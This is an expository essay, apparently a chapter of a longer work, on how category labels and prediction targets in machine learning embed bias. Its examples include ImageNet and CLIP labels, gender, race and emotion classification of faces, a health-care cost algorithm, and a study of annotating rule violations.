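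Yang and colleagues still question the 158 remaining labels. They stress that calling a label "safe" does not mean it is possible or ethical to infer it from a picture, and they wonder whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball". The second wording describes what the photograph shows rather than what the person is.

The researchers also studied who appeared in the remaining photographs, which required another set of categories. Annotators marked gender as male, female or unsure and skin as light, medium or dark. On average, only 6.2% of a label's pictures showed people with dark skin, but for "rapper" it was 66.4%. The researchers did not publish the annotations for individual photographs, because a wrong one could distress the person shown.

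Repairing ImageNet did not fix other collections built on WordNet. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found that Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures, contained at least 315 of ImageNet's 1,593 unsafe labels, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy". They also found racial slurs among the labels of Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures, whose creators withdrew it after press coverage of the findings.

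### Changing the list without changing the model

The repair of ImageNet changed both the labels and the photographs, so it is hard to tell how much the labels matter on their own. An experiment with CLIP, an image model OpenAI released in 2021, separates the two effects.

CLIP learned from pictures and accompanying text on the internet, without a fixed label set. One part of the model converts a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training brings the numbers for matching pictures and text closer together. To classify a picture, a user types in some labels, and CLIP selects the one whose numbers are closest to the picture's. The user can change the labels without retraining the model.

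*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports the experiment. The researchers took 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces designed to be balanced by race, gender and age, and gave CLIP 21 labels to choose from. Fourteen labels each paired one of FairFace's seven races with one of its two genders. Four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The researchers chose the last seven because they could demean people. The table shows the percentage of each group to which CLIP gave one of those seven labels.

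| Race in FairFace | Crime-related label (%) | Non-human label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP also gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. It gave non-human labels to Black people more than twice as often as to White people. The list of labels was the same for every group, so that difference also depended on what CLIP had learned. If the list had not included the four non-human labels, the rate would have been zero for everyone.

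People under 20 were the most likely to receive one of the seven labels. The researchers therefore added the label "child" and ran the test again. The next table shows the percentage of each age group that received a crime-related or non-human label.

| Age | Original list (%) | List with "child" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
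| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

Adding the label "child" removed almost nine-tenths of these errors for children aged three to nine and barely changed the figures for adults. The errors fell because the list now included a closer match, with no change to CLIP itself, so they will return if "child" is left off. The published figures do not show whether the change helped Black children as much as others.

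The researchers call their tests exploratory, and they chose the demeaning labels themselves, so the percentages do not measure how often a real product would make such errors. But the experiment is strong evidence that the choice of categories can matter by itself, because the weights and the photographs were the same both times.

The list of possible answers also affects accuracy when none of the words are insulting. In another test, CLIP matched surveillance camera stills to captions with 91.8% accuracy. When the researchers added a nearly correct caption, such as one describing a white car as red, accuracy fell to 51.1%. A developer could therefore make the same model look much better or worse by choosing different wrong answers.

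*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from OpenAI, concludes that users need to be taught how to design their categories. One team chose ImageNet's labels and published them, so critics could find "loser" on the list. CLIP lets many more people choose categories, and they can write a new list in a minute without showing it to anyone.

### Fixed lists since 2025

*Vision Generalist Model* (2025), a survey, contrasts closed vocabularies, in which developers fix the categories in advance, with open ones, which let a model identify things nobody listed. Open vocabularies are now common in research, but commercial image services still apply predefined labels to people. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that two of these services were more likely to label people with Down syndrome as children.

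Accuracy on ImageNet's thousand-label subset is still the figure that vision researchers report most often, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. The authors rewrote class names and definitions where needed and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. They did not reconsider which categories should exist, and they list "problematic categories" among the inherited faults they did not fix. All the annotators had a European background, which the authors say may have affected their understanding of classes such as "abaya", a robe worn by some Muslim women.

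Newer models can describe a picture in free text, but researchers often convert each answer to a category from a fixed list to score it. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* used a program to replace each free answer with the closest of ImageNet's thousand class names. It also tested models by putting all thousand names in the prompt and telling the model to pick one. The ranking of LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3.5 depended on which method the researchers used. Scored against ImageNet's original labels, LLaVA-OneVision got 62.0% and InternVL3.5 got 59.2% with free answers, but they got 43.4% and 64.1% respectively when they had to pick from the list.

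A fixed word list can also be used to filter labels after a model has generated them. For *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had a model name the objects in each picture freely, then kept only the words that appeared in an existing lexicon. This left 63,540 categories, three times as many as the full ImageNet, but still limited to words in the lexicon.

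*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from Meta that outlines everything in a picture matching a short phrase the user types, such as "striped cat". The user sees no list of categories, but the developers needed millions of example phrases to train the system. They took some of these from a taxonomy of 22.4 million entries with 17 top-level categories, based on the public database Wikidata. Their annotators could reject a phrase that was ambiguous or did not describe anything visible, an option that ImageNet's annotators never had. This option would exclude many labels like "philanthropist", though not necessarily an insult with a clear visual meaning.

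Carion and colleagues also give a good argument for fixed lists. If users can type anything, some phrases will have no settled meaning. People disagree about what looks "cozy" and whether a "mirror" includes its frame. Developers with a fixed list can define every class carefully in advance. Carion and colleagues instead had three experts annotate each test example and accepted more than one reading as correct. *OTTER* (2025), a system for tagging pictures, combines the two approaches by adding free tags to a fixed list.

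Researchers have also returned to the goal of illustrating a whole dictionary, which Yang and colleagues had named as one cause of ImageNet's problems. *Do I look like a `cat.n.01` to you?* (2025) notes that ImageNet's 2009 version covered only 5,247 of WordNet's roughly 80,000 groups of synonyms, and uses image generators to produce pictures for all of them. ImageNet's developers had to find photographs that annotators would accept, and for some words they found few or none. An image generator can produce a picture for almost any word, including words that no photograph could show to be true of a person.

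## Gender, race and emotion labels in face analysis

The researchers who repaired ImageNet treated labels for religion and sexual orientation as sensitive, but they still had annotators record the gender of people in the photographs. Commercial software was already labelling gender, and sometimes race. Face classification assigns labels such as gender, age range, race or emotion to a face, while face recognition tries to identify the person. The labels are mostly polite, unlike "loser", so critics have asked whom these short lists leave out and whether a face can show what the labels describe.

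### Where gender and race labels come from

For *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) read the documentation of 92 image databases mentioned in recent research papers on face analysis. Of these, 33 labelled individual pictures by gender or race, 25 described only the overall mix of people, and 34 gave no such information.

All 33 databases labelled gender, almost always as male or female. PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs, had the labels "male" and "attractive woman" but no "female" or "attractive man". Only 15 labelled race, and they had no scheme in common. One had two categories, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". The documentation for a Microsoft collection, since withdrawn, named "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" as the world's major races.

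Few databases explained their labels. Four of the 33 with gender labels described how annotators had decided on gender, and six of the 15 with race labels did so for race. Only two gave a source for their gender categories and three for their race categories. MORPH, which is built from public records, is one of the better documented. Its records gave conflicting races for 33 people. The curators settled some cases by majority and some by looking at the photographs until the team agreed, and put the rest under "Other".

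Developers who train a classifier on a database that does not document its labelling adopt a definition of race or gender that they cannot read. Missing documentation does not prove that the labelling was careless, and the survey did not cover companies' private databases.

### Two labels for gender

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, in *How Computers See Gender* (2019), tested commercial services on a wider range of people. They collected 2,450 clear photographs of single faces from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people used to describe their own gender. They ran the photographs through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft, each of which offered two gender labels.

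| Hashtag | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3 |
| #man | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 87.3 |
| #transman | 70.5 |
| #nonbinary, #agender, #genderqueer | 0 |

Amazon's service did worst on trans men, at 61.7%. The researchers suspected that the companies had trained their classifiers on few pictures of transgender people, although they could not inspect the training data. If they were right, better data might reduce these errors.

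A classifier that can answer only "male" or "female" has no correct answer for someone who is neither. The researchers therefore didn't need a test to enter the zero in the last row, and better data would not change it. Three of the seven hashtags fall outside the two labels, so even a perfect two-label classifier would get only 1,400 of the 2,450 pictures right, or 57%. An "unsure" option would let it avoid a wrong answer but not give the right one.

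The percentages are not estimates for the general population, because people who tag their gender publicly may look different from those who don't. The hashtags overlap too, since someone who uses #transwoman may also be non-binary.

A company can reply that its labels describe appearance, not identity. Clarifai called its feature "gender appearance" and its labels "masculine" and "feminine". Amazon tells developers in its documentation that its prediction does not indicate a person's gender identity. This distinction changes what counts as a correct label. Labeling a non-binary person's identity as male or female is wrong by definition, but "masculine" can be a correct description of their appearance if they look masculine to most observers.

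The new construct may be good enough for a rough count of shoppers, but not for a program that decides whether to call a customer "sir". One trans woman in the study had written that she spent an hour getting ready, and then someone at a shop called her "sir". Three of the four services also classified her as male.

The label can also hide how uncertain the classifier was. Clarifai gave a young woman standing beside a statue a 0.500002 probability of being female. A developer who stored only the winning label would not know that the two labels were almost equally probable.

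### Race labels with the same names

Datasets that use the same words for race may apply them differently. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared four datasets that researchers had used to study fairness in computer vision. All four had categories equivalent to Black, White, Asian and South Asian. Khan and Fu trained a separate classifier on each dataset, so that each learned that dataset's way of assigning race, and then gave all four classifiers the same faces.

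Each classifier matched the labels on 81% to 93% of new faces from its own dataset, but on an average of only 72% to 81% of faces from the other three. To test whether this was because each dataset was too small to contain every kind of face, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than the original four had, despite being trained on much less data. This suggests that the datasets also differed in their rules for assigning race.

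Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. They then collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, two from each region associated with a category.

| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
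| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the figures are rough. But the gaps are large, and Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets partly encode stereotypes. They suspect that agreement on "Black" was high because the datasets contained a narrow range of Black faces, perhaps mostly of people with West or Central African ancestry.

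One of the four datasets was FairFace, which OpenAI's researchers used to compare CLIP's errors by race. Agreement about FairFace's White faces was 0.44, the lowest for any category in any of the datasets. CLIP's error rates therefore depend partly on which faces FairFace's annotators labeled "White", and another dataset might have given different figures.

### Whether a face shows an emotion

Annotators can at least ask people how they describe their race or gender. It is harder to check an emotion label, since people may hide a feeling or be unable to name it. JAFFE, the set of photographs over which Michael Lyons disputed *Excavating AI*, has seven labels: happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and neutral. Crawford and Paglen listed the assumptions they saw in that label set:

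- Emotions are things that a photograph can show.
- There are six of them, plus a neutral state.
- A person's expression has a fixed relationship to what the person feels.
- That relationship is the same for all the women photographed.

Lyons denies that his team assumed any of this, and the team's own data count against some of it. Ten volunteers received a Japanese word for each emotion and photographed themselves posing it, without instructions on how to move their faces. Observers rated only 25% of the fear poses highest for fear, compared with 31% for surprise and 28% for disgust. They saw some expression in every "neutral" face. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans recognised one of the anger poses as anger.

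*Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets*, the team's original paper, used ratings partly because ratings capture blends of expressions. A developer who trains a classifier on the seven labels alone discards that information. The classifier must then give every face exactly one of the seven labels, with no "other" category for a face that looks bored or puzzled. An early classifier trained on JAFFE seemed to outperform people, but Lyons calls the comparison misleading because the classifier had learned from the pose labels and the human observers had never seen them.

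The six emotions come from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued from cross-cultural research that people everywhere recognise certain expressions. His basic-emotion theory dominated emotion research for decades. Its current supporters hold that each basic emotion has a typical expression, which people may vary, exaggerate or suppress according to custom and circumstance.

The main challenge came from *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review by five scientists with differing views of emotion. They examined the evidence on six emotions and concluded that people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. In one analysis they cite, which combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with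 a range of 11% to 35% across individual emotions.

A low rate means software will miss most episodes, and it can also make the detections misleading. Suppose workers are angry in 100 of 1,000 observed moments and scowl in 22% of those, giving 22 angry scowls. Suppose they also scowl in 5% of the other 900 moments, because they are concentrating or confused, giving another 45. A program that detected every scowl and labelled it "angry" would be right in 22 of 67 cases, or about a third. The 5% and the 100 angry moments are invented. Real figures for scowling without anger are scarce because most published studies do not report them.

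Much of the evidence for universal recognition of emotions came from experiments in which people matched faces to a short list of emotion words. Barrett and colleagues argue that such lists inflate agreement. Someone who sees a scowl and has to choose among six emotions will probably pick anger, but participants given other options have called the same face "determined" or "puzzled". When researchers asked Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to label faces in their own words, 65% of their answers for scowling faces were "anger", but they often used the word for frowning and gasping faces too. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed "fear" face as a threat.

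*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* also found little consistency in the facial expressions of actors photographed responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability. Some emotions, such as jealousy and regret, may have no distinctive facial expression.

The dispute continued after the 2019 review. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, 2021) used a neural network to analyse six million online videos from 144 countries and found that certain expressions tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or sports events, across 12 world regions. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. But the network learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India, so the study could not show that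 people elsewhere would use the same categories. A link between expressions and types of event also falls well short of showing what one person feels at a given moment.

### Withdrawals and the EU ban

Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its Cloud Vision service in February 2020 and replaced them with "person". It told developers that nobody can infer gender from appearance. The service had no separate gender classifier, but its image labels included gendered words. In the 2019 audit, for example, it applied the label "lady" to a trans man with long hair and red lipstick. Google kept a feature that estimated joy, sorrow, anger and surprise from faces.

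Microsoft went further in June 2022, announcing that it would retire the features of its Face service that inferred emotion, gender and age, along with attributes such as hair and make-up. Existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft's website had earlier described the emotions the service inferred as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions", but the company now cited a lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are. It kept some of these functions for an app that describes people to blind users. A fallible description of a friend's expression may be better for a blind person than none, and the friend can correct mistakes.

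The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers job applicants as well as employees. This matters because companies were experimenting in 2019 with software that tracked applicants' faces during interviews, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019).

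The ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so an employer can still use software to look for anger in the wording of an email. A call centre may monitor its customers' emotions by voice, but not its employees'. Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings extra duties that take effect later.

The Act's preamble criticises emotion recognition for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified. These shortcomings apply in shops as much as in offices, so they don't explain why the ban is limited to work and education. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power in those settings, where people may be unable to refuse. The ban's scope therefore depends on a judgment about whom to protect as well as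 on the science.

### Labels for audits and labels about individuals

Removing all demographic labels can hide discrimination. Suppose a company tests a face-unlocking system on 900 people with light skin and 100 with dark skin. It fails for 1% of the first group and 30% of the second, or 39 people in all. Without labels for skin colour, the company sees only the overall error rate of 3.9%. South Africa's government gives a similar reason for continuing to record race after apartheid.

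*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race because they considered racial categories unstable, and a dermatologist decided the final labels. These labels helped to expose the high error rates for darker-skinned women, which all three companies had reduced by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points by the time of a follow-up study (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019).

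This is a strong argument for using labels in audits, but it does not justify selling a service that labels strangers. People in an audit's test set can supply their own labels, and a mistake slightly changes an average. A commercial classifier infers labels for whoever is in front of the camera, and that person may never learn of them or be able to correct them. Google could therefore stop returning "man" and "woman" and still check its systems on volunteers who had stated their gender.

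Audit labels may also need to be more detailed than the system's own. *Gender Shades* used only male and female, because the services it tested did. The 2019 audit used hashtags that no service could return, which revealed the exclusion of non-binary people. Similarly, an error concentrated among Ethiopians could disappear in an average for everyone labelled Black.

The best source for an audit label depends on the kind of harm. Auditors need to know how people describe themselves to find out whether software misgenders them. An observer's judgment may be more useful for finding out whether software treats people worse because they look Black, since people are affected by the race others believe them to be.

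The two uses are hard to keep apart. Khan and Fu trained race classifiers on datasets meant for fairness research, and anyone else with the data could do the same. Publishing only overall statistics reduces that risk but makes it harder for outsiders to run new audits. The AI Act has different rules for each use. It bans systems that use biometric data to deduce an individual's race or sexual orientation, among other traits, but exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets. The ban does not cover gender. The Act also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect bias under strict conditions.

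The Geena Davis Institute, which studies women's representation in the media, worked with Google on software that measured how long men and women appeared in popular films. The software inferred each actor's gender, but the institute wanted only the totals, which showed that men had far more screen time. Automatic gender labels make such counts much faster, but they still miscount non-binary actors as men or women.

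The need for audits is a weaker reason to keep emotion labels than to keep race labels. For *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Rhue ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial services. One scored Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree, and the other scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Rhue needed race labels to find these disparities, which would not have existed if the services had returned no emotion labels.

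## Prediction targets in health care and rule enforcement

Race labels also helped researchers find a racial disparity in American hospitals. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but their software caused the disparity by predicting which patients would cost the most. A later experiment found a comparable gap in the enforcement of rules such as dress codes, where annotators labelled the same photographs differently depending on whether they were asked about a fact or about a breach of the rule.

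### Health need measured as cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to pick out candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained patients' health records from a large academic hospital and the scores that one widely used tool gave those patients. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next year. It did not use race. The hospital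 automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers tested whether Black and white patients with the same score went on to have the same outcomes on average. Their costs were roughly equal. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs the next year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health.

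Both results can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the gap averaged $1,801 a year. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Even insured patients may lack transport, be unable to leave work or distrust doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. They draw these explanations from earlier research, and the hospital's data do not show how much each one contributes to the gap.

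Three invented patients show how this affects a ranking.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Next year's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | $9,000 |
| Beth | 4 | $7,200 |
| Carol | 3 | $8,000 |

Ann and Beth are equally ill, but Beth cannot get time off work to see a specialist, so her care costs $1,800 less. A programme with two places would take Ann and Carol if it ranked patients by cost, but Ann and Beth if it ranked them by number of conditions. Better forecasting would not help Beth, because the table lists actual costs and even a perfect forecast of them would rank her last.

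To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers ran a simulation in which they swapped white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those whom the hospital would automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which real software has to predict, so a better target alone probably would not produce the same rise.

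### Retraining on other targets

The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, again leaving out race, and changed only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Black patients (%) | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
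| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

The cost model was best at finding expensive patients and the chronic-conditions model was best at finding ill ones, but the differences were only about four percentage points. A developer who compared the models only on predictive performance would see little reason to worry about the choice, even though the share of Black patients among those selected was nearly twice as high with the chronic-conditions model.

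Each target can be defended. Care programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might have the most to gain. Cost was also the industry's usual target, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. However, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and that they increase spending on things like primary care, which favours avoidable cost as the target. A count of chronic conditions is closer to health need, but it gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure. It also depends on diagnoses, so someone who rarely sees a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

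All three targets rest on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. To find out who would benefit, a hospital would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme, which is much harder than predicting illness. These estimates could change who gets a place, because nurses may be able to keep a moderately ill patient out of hospital but do little for a sicker one. The hospital cannot determine from its records which of these two patients should come first.

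When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In that larger group, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the prediction target from cost to an index that combined cost and health, keeping the same inputs and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

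New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that its software was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology. Optum, the UnitedHealth business that supplied the software, welcomed what it called the researchers' validation that the model was "highly predictive of cost". But Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that the company described their conclusions as "misleading", arguing that the score was only one of many pieces of information and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most.

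Nobody disputed that the model predicted cost well. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to check the claim that doctors would correct the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the programme. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and selecting those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9%. Doctors at this hospital therefore corrected only a small part of the disparity.

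Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. A developer who checks predicted costs against recorded costs will find no fault. Finding the disparity required a second set of outcomes, such as laboratory results, that the software was not designed to predict.

### Asking about facts and asking about violations

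Developers who automate the enforcement of a rule can train a model to detect the features that the rule forbids, such as obscene language. If a comment contains one of these features, it follows that the comment breaks the rule. This looks like a safe division of labour, in which the people who write the rule make the value judgment and annotators only report facts.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four made-up rules based on real policies. Any one of three features broke each rule.

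| Setting | Forbidden features |
|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on clothing; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; aggressive in appearance |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

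The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each setting and recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group, who never saw the rule, marked whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if an annotator marked any feature as present. A second group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then chose their reasons from the same three features. Twenty people from each group labelled each item.

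The fact questions produced more violations in all four settings. The two methods would have given the same results if people had judged the features the same way each time. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 37.8% of individual meals and 3.5% of individual comments.

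The first group might have lacked context, since an outfit can show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. The researchers therefore asked a third group the same fact questions and told them the purpose, such as finding meals that were "healthy and wholesome". This group's answers still differed significantly from those of the people who judged violations. For meals and dogs, they did not differ significantly from the first group's answers. In smaller checks, neither the order in which annotators gave their verdict and reasons nor whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it made a significant difference.

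The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against the verdicts of the people who had read the rule. The models trained on fact labels were less accurate and flagged more items that people had judged to comply with the rule. Using fact labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the smaller model on verdict labels instead improved it by 5.5%. This comparison is less certain because the results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

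The test favoured the models trained on verdicts because it also used verdicts as the correct answers. If the test had used the fact labels instead, the models trained on facts might well have scored higher, just as each of the two perfect comment classifiers did best on its own labels. The experiment is strong evidence that the two kinds of label are not interchangeable. A developer who treats verdicts as the correct labels also has to accept the researchers' view that such a system ought to reproduce the judgments people would reach.

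### Why combining facts gives harsher verdicts

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Wrongly finding that a dog violates a rule may harm its owner, which is more serious than misdescribing a medium-sized dog as "large".

The rule for setting thresholds could explain this. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a 60% chance that a dog counts as large. If the two possible errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2 and the annotator answers "large". If a wrongful finding is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 2/3 and the same annotator does not answer "large". The annotators' reasons fit this explanation. For 11 of the 12 features, people judging violations reported the feature less often than people only describing what they saw. So they seem to have wanted more evidence before calling a dog large, rather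 than accepting that it was large and then excusing it. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

When any one of several features is enough to break a rule, small differences in how annotators label each feature produce a larger difference in the verdict. Suppose that three borderline features each get a "yes" from 20% of annotators who are describing and 10% of those who are judging, and that the answers are independent. Then 49% of the first group (1 − 0.8³) and 27% of the second (1 − 0.9³) mark at least one feature, so a 10-point gap on each feature becomes a 22-point gap in the verdict.

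The stricter fact labels could reduce favouritism, since annotators who know that they are judging people may go easier on those they like. But the gap was widest for meals and dogs, where prejudice against a group of people is unlikely to have played much part, so fact labels would also remove ordinary leniency. Strict enforcement is a defensible policy for a landlord to choose, but a developer who uses fact labels because they seem neutral can make the policy stricter without anyone having decided to.

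The gap may be larger or smaller in real systems. The researchers chose items that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, so their collections probably contained more borderline cases than a random sample would. All the annotators lived in the United States or Canada, and none of their judgments affected a real tenant or pupil.

### How data scientists settle on a target

The hospital software's developers and the people who train models on fact labels could have produced these results without intending to. The University of Toronto, in its summary of the experiment, says factual data is tempting because it is often readily available and seems free of value judgments. Convenience also mattered in the car-loan project, which narrowed its definition of a good lead to a credit score above 500.

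Passi and Barocas found in their fieldwork that each step had ordinary reasons. Dealers had little incentive to tell the company which customers they had approved. American credit law prevented the company from getting exact scores without the customers' consent, so it relied on ranges from business partners. These ranges overlapped; one partner might use 476–525 and another 451–500. A single cutoff at 500 made them easier to combine. The team also considered buying more data, but its data scientist could not tell whether the data would help without buying it first. When the project stopped, a business analyst blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another. He no longer mentioned the original question of what made a lead good.

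In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen prediction targets. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with whatever is at hand. The interviewees wanted a target to be valid (to measure the intended concept), predictable, feasible with the resources they had, simple to explain and usable in other places. When a target fell short, they had five main ways of changing it.

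| Strategy | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Borrowing a target from earlier projects | Predicting whether an applicant's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so |
| Combining several quantities | Measuring "work ethic" by comparing students' grades with the grades their test scores predicted |
| Switching to another outcome | Predicting kidney problems in people with diabetes instead of heart problems |
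| Using a cheap stand-in and checking it against a better measure | Estimating reading ability from an early online lesson |
| Adjusting the definition | Revising the criteria for an animal disease with vets, 20 to 30 times |

The "work ethic" score shows how much a combined target can assume. A student with high test scores and low grades gets a poor score, although the student may be ill or working nights. The data scientist who devised the score found that its predictions matched which students stayed and graduated, and noticed while teaching first-year students that those with poor scores were more willing to copy homework. These observations suggest that the score measured something real, but they are weaker evidence that it measured effort.

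The project switched its prediction target from heart problems to kidney problems because heart problems were hard to predict. Some of the model's inputs were closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome, so a good result might not have meant much. The data scientist accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and said that the concern would matter more in a clinic.

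The people Guerdan and colleagues interviewed were often less flexible about predictive performance than about validity. One would not proceed with a model that scored below 0.7 on a common measure of it, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Validity has no single number like that, and in several projects people had relaxed their standards for it to get a simpler or more predictable target, which the researchers call "standard erosion". The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks and were recalling past work, so the study is better evidence of how erosion happens than of how common it is.

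### What practical limits excuse

Data scientists have a good reply to criticism of their targets. A model cannot learn from something nobody recorded, or as one interviewee put it, "you can't create data that don't exist". A target that the data cannot predict is useless. Better records also cost money, and labeling 8,000 items for the experiment on rules cost almost $24,000. Better measurement can also burden the people it is meant to help. The developer who estimated reading ability from an online lesson did not want to test pupils more often, because tests would take time from their school day.

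Guerdan and colleagues give another reason for making do with a stand-in. Data scientists often discover what a record can measure only by working with it, so they may be unable to follow some researchers' advice to fix the target before training any model. The reading project depended on such a discovery. Its developer checked the stand-in against the available test scores and used it to judge whether rewritten lessons helped weaker readers. An error could have misled the company about its lessons, but it would not have denied a particular child a place in a programme.

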